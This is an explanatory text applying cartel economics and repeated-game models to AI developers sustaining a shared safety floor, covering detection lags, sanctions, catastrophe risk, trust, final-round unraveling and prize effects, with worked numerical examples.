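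Cheating seems to have destroyed fewer cartels than economists expected. In four samples of international cartels, secret cheating and open disagreements, such as quarrels over market shares, together ended between 24% and 59% of the cartels. Levenstein and Suslow also compared case studies of 19 industries, covering 50 cartel episodes, in which the two causes were easier to tell apart.

| Cause of breakdown in the case studies | Share of episodes |
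|---|---|
| New firms entering the market | Just over a third |
| Bargaining problems | About a quarter |
| War | 15% |
| Legal action | A little over 10% |
| Cheating | Less than 10% |

Researchers tend to choose long-lived or unusual cartels for case studies, so cheating may have been more destructive in other cartels. The nineteenth-century American railway cartels are a disputed example.

Even when members cheated, the response was often mild. Genesove and Mullin (2001), whose work Levenstein and Suslow summarise, studied a cartel of American sugar refiners that met every week. Its trade association, the Sugar Institute, served as a kind of court where an accused firm could try to prove its innocence. Outside the South, the other refiners ignored violations or matched them, but did not abandon the agreement.

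Matching a rival's cut would not be enough to protect the floor in the running example. A developer that cut first would get 16 until its rival matched the cut, and could then return to 10 by stopping. But if the rival found out within a week, a fine worth four days' payoff would remove the gain. Weekly meetings may have let the refiners be lenient, because nobody could profit for long.

Bromine producers usually settled violations of their agreement by negotiating a payment from one firm to another, but they still needed to be able to retaliate. When war prevented the German producers from exporting, the American company Dow realised that they could no longer punish it and began selling in regions that the agreement reserved for them. Dow's behaviour suggests that a threat can matter a great deal even if nobody carries it out.

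Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, tested compensation and retaliation on 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They estimated the yearly risk that a cartel would break up, and distinguished collapses caused by prosecutors from those caused by internal problems or the entry of new firms. A third of the cartels compensated members whose sales differed from the plan, and these were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against perceived cheating were significantly more likely to collapse for reasons other than prosecution, and the paper concludes that cartels that "have to punish are not stable cartels."

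This does not prove that retaliation breaks cartels up. A cartel in trouble has more cheating to retaliate against, and one with an effective threat may never have to use it, in which case the data would show no retaliation. The sample also excludes cartels that escaped conviction. The finding about compensation is more useful to AI developers, because they can agree on a compensation scheme before anything goes wrong.

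Theory gives some reasons to expect compensation to work. *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales* models firms that can see each other's sales but not each other's prices, as in the lysine and vitamin cartels. For a class of such markets, punishments that fall equally on all firms cannot sustain collusion, but a scheme in which firms that exceed their quotas compensate the others can. Harrington and Skrzypacz extend this to firms whose sales are also private, and find conditions under which they will report their sales truthfully and pay each other based on the reports.

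A cartel can work without payments between its members. Levenstein and Suslow cite a study of companies that rigged bids to supply milk to schools. The companies in Florida paid each other, while those in Texas seem to have divided up the market, and both groups earned close to monopoly profits.

Compensation requires a unit for measuring the breach. Harrington and Skrzypacz report that two members of the lysine cartel wanted to give each company its own territory, but another producer, Archer Daniels Midland, persuaded the group to use sales quotas instead. A company that exceeded its quota could then compensate for the excess by the ton. A safety floor set as a share of compute would give AI developers a similar unit. A developer that fell short could owe the missing computing time to a joint testing programme, plus a surcharge to make cheating unprofitable. This would repair some of the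 damage to safety but would not undo the lead the developer had gained.

### Sanctions open to AI developers

AI developers can hurt each other in ways other than racing, some of which depend on suppliers, customers or the public. The speeds in the table are rough guesses, measured from when a reviewer confirms a breach.

| Sanction | Who bears the cost besides the offender | Speed | Does it hit only the offender? |
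|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals cut their own safety effort | All developers and the public | About three months | No |
| Exclusion from shared research and incident data | Partners, who lose the offender's contributions | Days | Mostly |
| Loss of cloud or chip supply | Suppliers, and the offender's customers | Days for cloud, months for chips | Mostly |
| Worse terms from customers and insurers | Customers who have to switch | At the next renewal | Yes, if the verdict names it |
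| Forfeited deposit | Nobody | Days | Yes |
| Public exposure | Other developers, if the public blames them all | Days | Not always |

Exclusion works only if developers share something worth having. Suppose access to joint research and incident reports is worth 3 a year to each of them. A permanently excluded developer would then get 7 a year while the floor holds, and the threat of this would deter cuts to safety if rivals respond within eight months. Exclusion also avoids the three-month delay rivals would need to move staff and compute into a race. If embedded evaluators could confirm a breach in two months, even a permanent loss of 0.7 a year would be enough to deter it. Rivals would have to respond to a second cut by racing, because an excluded developer would otherwise have nothing left to lose.

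Withholding incident data from a developer that has just neglected safety could make its systems even more dangerous, because the data help prevent accidents. Its partners would do better to withhold commercially valuable research and keep sending it warnings.

Losing a cloud provider could stop a developer's work within days, so it is perhaps the most severe sanction on the list. It is also among the least credible, because a supplier that cut off a customer with purchase commitments as large as Anthropic's would give up a lot of income to enforce someone else's agreement. Any supplier that stayed out of the boycott could take the business, and rivals that organised the boycott might face an antitrust complaint. A supplier's threat would be more credible if its contracts let it delay new chips while continuing to run existing services, because it would then lose less by acting.

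Customers and insurers act in their own interest, so nobody has to persuade them to carry out the punishment. An insurer that learns of skipped tests has reason to charge more, just as it would for a building without sprinklers. But with yearly contracts, a breach confirmed just after renewal doesn't affect the price for almost twelve months, which is most of the tolerable lag in the running example. A clause that lets the insurer reprice as soon as a reviewer reports a breach would remove this delay.

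Public exposure takes almost no effort and makes several of the other sanctions possible, since customers cannot react to a breach they have not heard of. Its direct effect is hard to predict. Some buyers may not care how a model was tested, and others may conclude that no developer is trustworthy, which would hurt those that kept to the floor. A verdict that names the offender and confirms that the others complied reduces this risk.

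Deposits do best on all three counts, but developers have to pay them before anyone has cheated, which may be hard for a young company short of money. Refusing to pay also gives rivals some evidence about a developer's intentions, although the developer may simply need the cash.

Cutting safety in reply is the only sanction a developer can impose without a contract, a reviewer or anyone else's help, so it is the natural last resort against an offender that ignores all other sanctions. It is also the only sanction that may endanger the developer that uses it.

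## Catastrophic risk and the threat to race

A race between AI developers could cause a disaster that ends everyone's profits. A developer that races to punish its rival therefore exposes itself to the same danger. But the danger also makes cutting safety less attractive, even to a developer that would not be caught.

Suppose that in the running example a disaster strikes at a yearly rate λ while either developer is below the floor, never strikes while both keep it, and leaves both with nothing. A developer that cuts then discounts its payoffs at ρ + λ, while one that keeps the floor still discounts at ρ. Cutting does not pay if

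[D(1 − e^(−(ρ+λ)L)) + N·e^(−(ρ+λ)L)] / (ρ + λ) ≤ C/ρ.

With ρ = 0.6, the tolerable lag grows from 14 months when there is no danger to 17 months at λ = 0.1 and 23 months at λ = 0.2. Once λ reaches 0.36, a developer gains nothing by cutting, even if its rival never finds out.

The danger also makes racing less valuable. At λ = 0.2, permanent racing is worth 4/0.8, or 5, to each developer, while forgiving the breach would be worth 16.7. A developer that expects its rival to race would still race too, because keeping the floor alone yields 0. The running example therefore can't show when a developer would refuse to race. That would require a model in which a developer that slows down alone still earns something and may reduce the danger.

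### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh build such a model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, disaster arrives at a rate that may rise with the firm's distance past it. The danger lasts until the threshold catches up, even if both firms pause. Pacing means developing at speed g, along the threshold.

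Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits of e^(αA − βB), where α > β > 0. A firm's own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, but both firms gain if they advance together. Both firms discount the future at rate r.

The firms choose how fast to progress, not how much to spend on safety, and nothing they do changes the pace of safety work. The results therefore apply most directly to a limit on the rate of progress, and less directly to a floor that reserves a share of compute for safety.

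By contrast, in an older model by Armstrong and colleagues, described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Less safety gives it a better chance of winning, but the winner's level of safety is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Firms choose only once, so none can retaliate.

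### Three levels of risk

Fudenberg and Koh begin with Markov perfect equilibria, in which a firm's speed depends only on the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold, not on their past actions. In their pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader either waits for it or races for a while before waiting. When the firms are level on the threshold, they pace.

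Their Theorem 1 compares two cutoffs with the "effective hazard", the constant disaster rate that would make a joint race from the threshold worth as much to each firm as it is under the actual risk.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The next table helps explain them. It applies the paper's assumptions to a disaster rate that is constant above the threshold, and gives the total value to a firm that starts level with its rival on the threshold if neither ever changes speed. (These are calculations from the model, not results that the paper reports.)

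| Disaster rate | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival paces | Pace while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.333 | 0.222 |

At a rate of 0.3, both firms prefer a joint race, so they have no reason to agree on restraint. At 0.9 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in the same order as in the running example. At 1.5 neither gains by racing ahead of a rival that paces, so they have a coordination problem.

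Each cutoff is the amount by which racing speeds up a firm's profit growth. A firm gains from racing when this amount exceeds the disaster rate. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. If only one firm races, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, or 1, because its rival's progress stays the same.

At a rate of 1.5, the table still shows that a firm does better by racing than by pacing if its rival races. A firm that slows down from a level start loses profits without reducing the danger, because its rival then sets the frontier. But a firm that is even slightly ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down. For a leader that stayed ahead, pacing would be worth 0.333 and racing only 0.286. A Markov perfect equilibrium requires each firm to choose its best reply from every position, including a lead, so constant racing is not one.

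Between the cutoffs, the benefit of slowing down depends on what the rival does next. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a disaster rate that rises with the distance above the threshold. The leader is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 time units. If both firms race from then on, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. By the paper's formula, it would have gotten 0.370 if the rival had joined it in pacing. The leader therefore loses by slowing down against a rival that always races, although both firms prefer joint pacing.

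Pacing is also harder to reach once firms are above the threshold, and an agreement to slow down made then may not be worth keeping. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9, two evenly matched firms above the threshold prefer a joint pause only if safety work will catch up within about 0.12 time units. If the wait is longer, the growth they lose and the danger they face during the pause lead them to prefer racing.

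Faster safety work makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs drop to 0.2 and 0.4, so a constant disaster rate of 0.3 would support pacing as well as racing. Patience helps only if the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race. With a constant disaster rate, the cutoffs don't depend on r.

### When the threat to race stops being credible

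Firms can also base their choices on what happened earlier. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 3 applies grim trigger to this model, so any departure from pacing starts a permanent race. If the disaster rate never exceeds (1 − g)α, a subgame-perfect equilibrium with permanent joint pacing exists exactly when each firm values permanent joint pacing at least as highly as a joint race at every capability level they reach along the way. The result also covers firms with different profits.

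The condition contains no separate patience threshold because firms see any departure immediately, so the departing firm gains no head start. Likewise, if the detection lag in the running example were zero, the floor would hold whenever C is at least N.

A joint race is the harshest punishment these firms can impose. A firm can guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race by racing, because its rival cannot go faster than full speed.

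Above the upper cutoff, the threat of a mutual race fails because the leader would refuse to race. Suppose one firm breaks the agreement and pulls ahead. Its rival has good reason to race after it, because a firm that is behind does not set the frontier and adds no danger by catching up. But grim trigger requires the leader to keep racing too, and at a disaster rate of 1.5 the leader would rather slow down and wait.

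At a disaster rate of 1.5, pacing survives without the threat to race because the danger of disaster is enough to deter a firm from racing. A firm that races ahead of a pacing rival gets 0.333 instead of 0.400, even if the rival never responds.

Between 0.5 and 1, by contrast, the firms need the threat to race and would carry it out. At 0.9, each would lose about 14% of the value of pacing by racing, and the race would expose both to disaster. Both would gain by calling it off together, so Farrell and Maskin's objection about renegotiation applies here too.

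Below the lower cutoff, threats may be useless. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that perpetual racing is then the only subgame-perfect outcome for firms that start level on the threshold, provided that r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). With the parameters above, the sum would have to exceed 5, so the result does not cover this example. Firms that discount less heavily might find a more complicated arrangement, but not permanent joint pacing, because each firm would do better by racing.

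A firm that pauses alone has some protection even without a threat to race. Its rival would also lose everything in a disaster, so the rival has reason to wait for safety work to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh use this to put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any date in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Their proof requires safety work to advance at more than half the maximum speed of development and r to exceed α.

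### Hidden internal models

Proposition 4 adds a delay, L, between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals cannot see the model, and it neither earns profits nor creates danger. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. It keeps this lead permanently because both firms then race at the same speed.

If the disaster rate λ is constant above the threshold, the paper's formula for the value of secret racing simplifies to

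B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL)) / k + e^(−kL) / [k + β(1 − g)], where k = r − α + βg + λ.

The first term is the payoff while the rival still paces, and the second is the payoff once both firms race. Pacing is worth P(0) = 1/[r − g(α − β)], or 0.4 with the same parameters. The longest delay that sustains pacing, L*, solves B(L*) = P(0). The figures below are calculated from the paper's formula.

| Disaster rate λ | Longest delay L* (time units) |
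|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

When the risk of catastrophe is lower, deterring firms from racing in secret therefore requires faster detection. If the risk is moderate, only a quick response deters them, while at a rate of 1 or more the risk alone is enough.

The model's time units have no fixed length. If a discount rate of 3 per unit corresponded to the running example's 0.6 a year, a unit would last five years. The longest delay would then be about three years at a disaster rate of 0.18 a year, but only five months at 0.12. Developers would need to know the risk much more precisely than anyone does now to tell which delay applied.

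Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators who track internal research could shorten or eliminate this delay. This would make joint pacing possible in more cases, but would not guarantee it. With hidden models, joint racing is a Nash equilibrium whatever the delay or risk, because when firms start even, one that slows down alone does not lower the frontier.

The assumption that models are harmless before deployment is doubtful, since developers already use their most advanced models internally. If internal models are dangerous too, both secret racing and ordinary pacing are riskier than the formula implies. Pacing is riskier because, in this game, a firm that paces always has an undeployed system more advanced than safety work can yet support.

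### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* leaves out the choice of speed. Both firms develop at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. Only further development is dangerous, as if disaster would strike when the technology crossed some unknown level. Once both firms have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning profits from what they have already built.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees the other stop, no equilibrium takes the technology past a certain ceiling. The ceiling is the point where the disaster rate rises to equal the proportional gain in profits a firm would make by advancing while its rival stood still. Neither firm has to threaten the other, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, having nothing more to gain by continuing alone.

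Competing firms can still take the technology much further than a single firm would. In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology, and the disaster rate rises as the technology advances. With one set of parameters, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two rivals with equal technology could continue up to about 3.5.

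The paper then assumes that a firm learns that its rival has stopped racing only after a random delay. News arrives at rate ω, so the delay averages 1/ω. Until then, the firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing. In the running example, the delay is in detecting cheating rather than restraint.

Suppose profits take the same exponential form as before and the disaster rate is constant and greater than α. If nobody doubts the other's rationality, racing forever is an equilibrium when ω is below

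rα / (λ − α + β).

With the paper's values of r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, this threshold is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 time units before the rival notices. In a race, disaster would arrive after one time unit on average. Per unit of current profits, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever 1.18, and stopping alone 0.74 if the rival never notices. Because stopping together is worth so much more, a firm will stop first even if the rival is likely to notice too late.

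If news travels more slowly than the threshold, firms may still stop in other equilibria, but nothing rules out a race that continues until disaster. If it travels faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, though they may go too far because each would like the other to stop first. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, when monitoring is fast, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

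### Doubts about the rival

A firm may also fear that its rival would never stop. *Racing to Ruin* represents this by making each firm rational with probability p and otherwise a "crazy type" that always races. It defines trust as the odds that the rival is rational, p/(1 − p).

Rational firms can stop racing in two ways. Both can stop on a known date, but each is then tempted to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. Or one can stop first and hope that its rival is rational and will hear the news soon. In the main case, where stopping first requires more trust than stopping together, there are three zones of trust.

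- With low trust, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody stops.
- With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the trust needed to go first divided by the actual trust.

Faster detection can move firms from medium trust to low trust before it moves them to high trust. The table uses the paper's parameters and odds of 0.09 (about an 8% chance) that the rival is rational.

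| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | Zone | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.3 time units | Medium | Rational firms stop on a known date, or nobody stops |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | Low | Nobody stops |
| Less than 0.56 | High | Going first can pay, so endless racing becomes less likely |

When news is slow, a firm that waits for confirmation has to race for a long time under the threat of disaster, so it prefers to stop on the known date. Faster news shortens this dangerous wait, so each firm waits to see the other stop, and neither does. A firm gains by stopping first only when news is faster still, because a rational rival will then follow quickly.

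Even with immediate detection, the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is about 30% at odds of 0.09.

An 8% chance of rationality is enough for cooperation only because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. In the running example, where keeping the floor is worth only 2.5 times as much as racing, the required confidence was 76% with a one-year lag. The 8% figure therefore matters less than the finding that a modest improvement in monitoring can make things worse for developers that plan to stop together on a fixed date.

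### Where the assumptions matter

Most of these results concern two firms with equal prospects. *Racing to Ruin*'s argument for a ceiling extends to more firms if each sees the others stop at once, but its results on trust cover only two firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calibrates a related model of racing AI labs and holds each lab's share of research fixed.

The two-firm models also make the danger depend only on the leader's technology. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that if a firm close behind the leader added to the risk, a firm that stopped would make it safer for its rivals to continue and might encourage them to race for longer.

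Both models also assume that everyone knows the risk. A real developer that considers disaster very unlikely would refuse to stop, as a crazy type does, even if it were perfectly rational. Better evidence about the danger might change its mind, but more evidence about its rival's conduct would not.

If developers diverted resources from safety work to racing, safety work would not advance at a fixed speed. If this lowered g from 0.5 to 0.4, the lower cutoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and a constant disaster rate of 0.55 would no longer support pacing. A shared research programme could instead raise g, but each developer might then prefer to let its rival pay for the research. The model leaves out this temptation.

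How much risk restrains firms also depends on whether stopping removes the risk. *Racing to Ruin* considers the case where the danger persists after both firms stop. A firm then stops when its proportional gain from advancing falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the disaster rate and λ′ is the rate at which further development raises it. With r and λ′ both at 0.1, a firm facing a disaster rate of 0.1 stops once its gain falls to 0.5. A firm facing a rate of 0.9 continues until its gain falls to 0.1, because it has little left to lose. Developers who already believe that catastrophe is likely may therefore be harder to restrain than those who believe it is unlikely.

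In both papers, firms eventually get accurate information about each other. False alarms do much more harm when a race can end in disaster. The running example has quarterly reviews, a 10% false-alarm rate and a 60% detection rate. If disaster strikes at a rate of 0.1 a year while anyone is below the floor, the danger helps to deter cheating, so a punishment of two quarters is enough instead of four. The developers would still spend about a sixth of their time racing, and over ten years they would face roughly a 15% chance of disaster even if nobody cheated.

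## Lasting leads, rising stakes and a last round

So far, every year of the running example has offered the same payoffs, and no developer has known which year would be the last. In practice, a developer that cuts may keep its lead after its rivals respond, the sums at stake may grow from year to year, and developers may anticipate the last year.

### A known final date

Suppose both developers know that their rivalry will end after year 10, perhaps because a government programme will then take over all advanced development. Neither can be punished later for cutting safety below the floor in year 10, so both cut. In year 9, each can foresee that the other will cut in year 10 whatever happens now. Cutting in year 9 therefore brings no extra punishment, and both cut then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so they never keep the floor. Game theorists call this backward induction.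 Moving the final date to year 100 makes the argument longer but doesn't change the result.

An uncertain end blocks the unraveling argument at its first step, because no year is certain to be the last. With an ending hazard of 0.5, there is always a 61% chance of another year in which the rival could retaliate. But if everyone knows that the rivalry will end by year 10 at the latest, the safety floor unravels again, even if the rivalry will probably end much sooner.

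A warning shortly before the end does less damage. Suppose developers always get a year's notice but cannot predict when it will come. Both cut in the final year, whether or not anyone has cut before. Until the notice arrives, each developer therefore weighs the same gains and losses as before, and the floor can hold under the same conditions, with h as the rate at which notice arrives. Private notice is more dangerous, because a developer that alone knows it is close to a decisive breakthrough can cut while its rival still keeps the floor.

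In some games, cooperation need not unravel even when players know which round is last. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long enough finite game has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its minimax payoff. The crucial condition is that a single round has several equilibria, and each player does better in some than in others. Players can then reward good behaviour by playing a better equilibrium at the end. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so its players can't use this reward.

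Suppose that in year 10 the developers also decide whether to join a shared research programme. Each gains 7 if both join, and a developer that joins alone loses 1. Each does best by matching its rival's choice, so the last year now has two equilibria. Both developers cut safety in either one, but they get 11 each if they join and 4 each if they stay out. They can therefore agree in advance to join only if nobody has cut safety before year 10. A developer that cuts in year 9 then gains 6 and loses 7 a year later. With a fixed end and no risk of the game ending sooner, the yearly δ is 0.90, so the loss is worth 6.3 in year 9, which is more than the gain. An earlier cut would lose even more, so the floor holds for the first nine of the ten years.

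*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) showed that not every player needs to care which single-round equilibrium is played in the last round. If some do, their behaviour in the rounds just before it can reward or punish the rest.

A familiar objection to the threat in this example is that, after a breach in year 9, both developers would still prefer 11 to 4 and could agree to start the programme anyway. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, acknowledge that such renegotiation may undermine equilibria of finite games, and study which payoffs survive it. As the games grow longer, the surviving payoffs approach either a single outcome, or a range of outcomes in which no player can gain without another losing.

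Cooperation can also unravel in a game with no last round. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which two players get 2 each if they cooperate and 0 each if both defect. A player that defects alone gets x, and its victim loses 3. The discount factor declines towards 0.5 without reaching it. If x is 5, the patience threshold is (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6. The discount factor eventually drops below that for good, so cooperation must fail at some point, and backward induction then rules it out in every earlier round. If x is 4, the threshold is 0.5, and cooperation can last because the discount factor always stays above it.

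Benoît and Krishna conclude that whether a game is finite or infinite matters less than whether the last stretch of play, however long, leaves players something to lose. Developers who expect a safety floor to become unworkable in 2030 may therefore struggle to maintain it now, even though the game continues after 2030. A less demanding floor that would still work after that date could give them a reason to maintain the stricter one until then.

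### A prize for the winner

The patience threshold is based on the assumption that a developer's payoff after the rivalry ends does not depend on whether it cut beforehand. Suppose instead that the winner receives a prize of 40 when the rivalry ends. If both developers keep the floor or both cut from the start, each has a 50% chance of winning. A developer that cuts alone has a 60% chance.

The rivalry ends at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, and the winner then receives a prize worth 40. A developer with a 50% chance of winning expects 0.5 × 0.5 × 40, or 10 a year, on top of its ordinary payoff. One with a 60% chance expects 0.5 × 0.6 × 40, or 12 a year. A developer that cut safety may lose its edge when its rival responds, or may keep it until the rivalry ends.

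| | No prize | Edge vanishes on detection | Edge persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep (C) | 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Cuts alone (D) | 16 | 16 + 12 = 28 | 16 + 12 = 28 |
| After detection (N) | 4 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 + 12 = 16 |
| Lowest δ, (D − C)/(D − N) | 6/12 = 0.50 | 8/14 = 0.57 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| L*, ln[(D − N)/(D − C)]/0.6 | 13.9 months | 11.2 months | 8.1 months |

Quarterly reviews, which have a total detection lag of twelve months, sustained the floor without the prize, but with the prize they fail in both cases. Embedded evaluators, which have a lag of five months, still sustain it in both.

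The prize affects L* only because cutting changes each developer's chance of winning it. If each had a 50% chance whatever it did, the prize would add 10 to every payoff and L* would stay at 14 months. If cutting gives a developer an edge of ten percentage points, L* falls as the prize grows.

| Prize | L* if the edge vanishes | L* if the edge persists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 months | 13.9 months |
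| 40 | 11.2 months | 8.1 months |
| 80 | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 120 | 8.1 months | 0 |

If the prize is 120 and breaking the safety floor gives a developer a lasting lead, the developer gains as much from its better chance of winning as it loses in the race that follows, so even immediate detection would barely deter it.

The last column understates how much fast detection helps, because its figures are calculated as if a developer had the full edge from its first day of cutting. A cut that rivals discover within a week would surely give the developer a smaller lead. Leads may also fade. If the edge halved every year after detection, L* with a prize of 40 would be just under ten months.

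A shorter expected rivalry does more harm when there is a prize, because the developers discount later punishment more and expect the prize sooner. At h = 1, L* is 7.6 months without a prize. With a prize of 40 and a lasting edge, L* falls to two months, less than the three months rivals need to respond after confirming a breach.

Developers could narrow the gap between winning and losing by agreeing to share the prize. If the winner had to give the loser a quarter of it, winning would be worth 30 and losing 10. The difference would drop from 40 to 20, and L* with a lasting edge would rise from 8 months to almost 11. But the winner would have little reason to pay once the rivalry was over, so the developers would need a contract that a court would enforce.

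*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests that a safety floor alone may leave most of the contest in place. In its calibrated model, three laboratories complete a "takeoff period" in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under a common rule. The common rule doesn't change any laboratory's chance of the prize, because they all finish at the same time. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its compute to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6% if they still race, while the common rule lowers it to 4.1%. These figures illustrate how a prize can drive a race but don't measure how strongly it does so, because the calibration sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories devote half of their compute to research.

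### When patient firms prefer to fight

In the running example, a developer has to wait for the rivalry to end before it can win. It might also try to end the rivalry by driving its competitors out of business. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2017) studies firms that can go bankrupt after a run of low profits and never return. Their financial strength changes at random, everyone can observe it, and a strong firm is more likely to survive a price war than a weak one. Firms that share the cartel's profits are safe from bankruptcy.

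Suppose two such firms can together earn 20 a year by cooperating, and a sole survivor can also earn 20. A firm at its strongest has a 70% chance of winning a price war. If it is patient enough to ignore the cost of the war, it can guarantee itself an average of about 14 a year by starting one. Each firm can wait until it is strong, so each will keep cooperating only if it expects to earn at least about 14 a year by doing so. Together they would need about 28, but only 20 is available, so the firm that is currently strong attacks before it loses its advantage.

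The weaker firm would promise a larger share of future profits to avoid the war, but Wiseman explains that the other firm knows the weaker firm would break this promise once it became strong. He proves that if the strongest firm's chance of winning, multiplied by the monopoly profit, exceeds an equal share of the cartel's profit, sufficiently patient firms start a price war almost immediately in every Nash equilibrium. The war lasts until at most one firm remains.

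Patience can therefore make peace harder to sustain, the opposite of its effect in the folk theorem. Suppose the war lasts three years and the firms earn nothing during it. With a discount rate of 0.1, waiting three years lowers the value of 14 to 10.4, slightly more than the 10 each firm gets by sharing. With the running example's rate of 0.6, the value falls to 2.3, and the firm prefers peace. Developers who expect a long rivalry are better able to punish cheating, but they also have more years to enjoy a monopoly.

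Wiseman's examples include a price war from 1824 to 1826 on the steamboat route between New Jersey and Manhattan. The line run by Cornelius Vanderbilt at one point charged nothing and offered passengers a free dinner, and its poorer competitor collapsed. By contrast, firms in the American railway cartel of the 1880s could not drive each other out of business, because courts relieved bankrupt railways of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business.

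The result depends on how much a sole survivor would earn. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms sell to customers with different tastes and together earn twice what either could earn alone, so neither gains by destroying the other, however strong it is. AI developers may be closer to this case if customers want different models for different uses than if one model could serve nearly everyone. The possibility of new competitors can also preserve cooperation, since two incumbents can threaten a newcomer with a harsher price war than one survivor could.

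A stronger firm may also stay peaceful if it gets more of the profits. Wiseman constructs a case in which equal sharing fails to keep the peace but giving the stronger firm 90% succeeds. Developers who share a safety floor could copy this by requiring less safety work from whichever developer is ahead, but that would put the weakest safeguards on the most advanced systems. Offering the leader a larger share of joint research income would be safer.

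A safety floor can also survive a price war, as long as the weaker developer can afford to keep meeting it. But a company close to bankruptcy has little future profit to lose, so its rival's threats no longer deter it from cutting safety.

### Rising and falling stakes

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) shows why members of a cartel can be most tempted to cheat when demand is high. In the model, demand rises and falls at random from one period to the next, and firms see its current level before they choose their prices. A firm that undercuts the others in a boom captures unusually large sales. The punishment comes in later periods, when demand is expected to be average, so the firm loses the same future profit whether it cheats in a boom or a slump.

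The same thing happens in the running example if a single year has unusually high stakes. With yearly detection and a δ of 0.55, the later losses from a cut are worth 7.3 today. The gain from cutting is normally 6, so it exceeds the loss once the current year's payoffs are more than 22% above normal. In a year with doubled payoffs, a developer would gain 12 by cutting and the floor would fail. The floor can survive higher stakes if detection is faster. If rivals responded within a quarter, it could hold even when one quarter's stakes were six times the normal level.

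A cartel can survive a boom in demand by requiring less restraint from its members. Rotemberg and Saloner show that above a certain level of demand, the firms do best to lower their common price so that no firm gains much by undercutting it. If they compete on price and have constant costs, the price they can sustain falls steadily as demand rises further. A cartel that could choose only between full collusion and open competition would break down during these booms and earn less.

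Developers could likewise switch to the lighter floor considered earlier, under which each gets 8 in an ordinary year and a lone cheat gets 10. When stakes double, a developer that cut below this floor would gain only 4, less than the 7.3 it would lose later. If all kept to the floor, each would get 16 that year, compared with 8 in a race. But high commercial stakes may coincide with powerful new systems, when a lighter floor is most dangerous. The developers could instead keep the full floor and ask for larger deposits. A deposit of about 8.6, forfeited a year after the cut begins, would be enough to deter cutting when stakes double.

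Rotemberg and Saloner assume that a boom gives no information about future demand. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, assume instead that firms expect demand to rise and fall in a cycle. The gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, because they would then lose little profit in a price war. In their model, firms charge less when demand is falling than when it is rising, even at the same level of demand.

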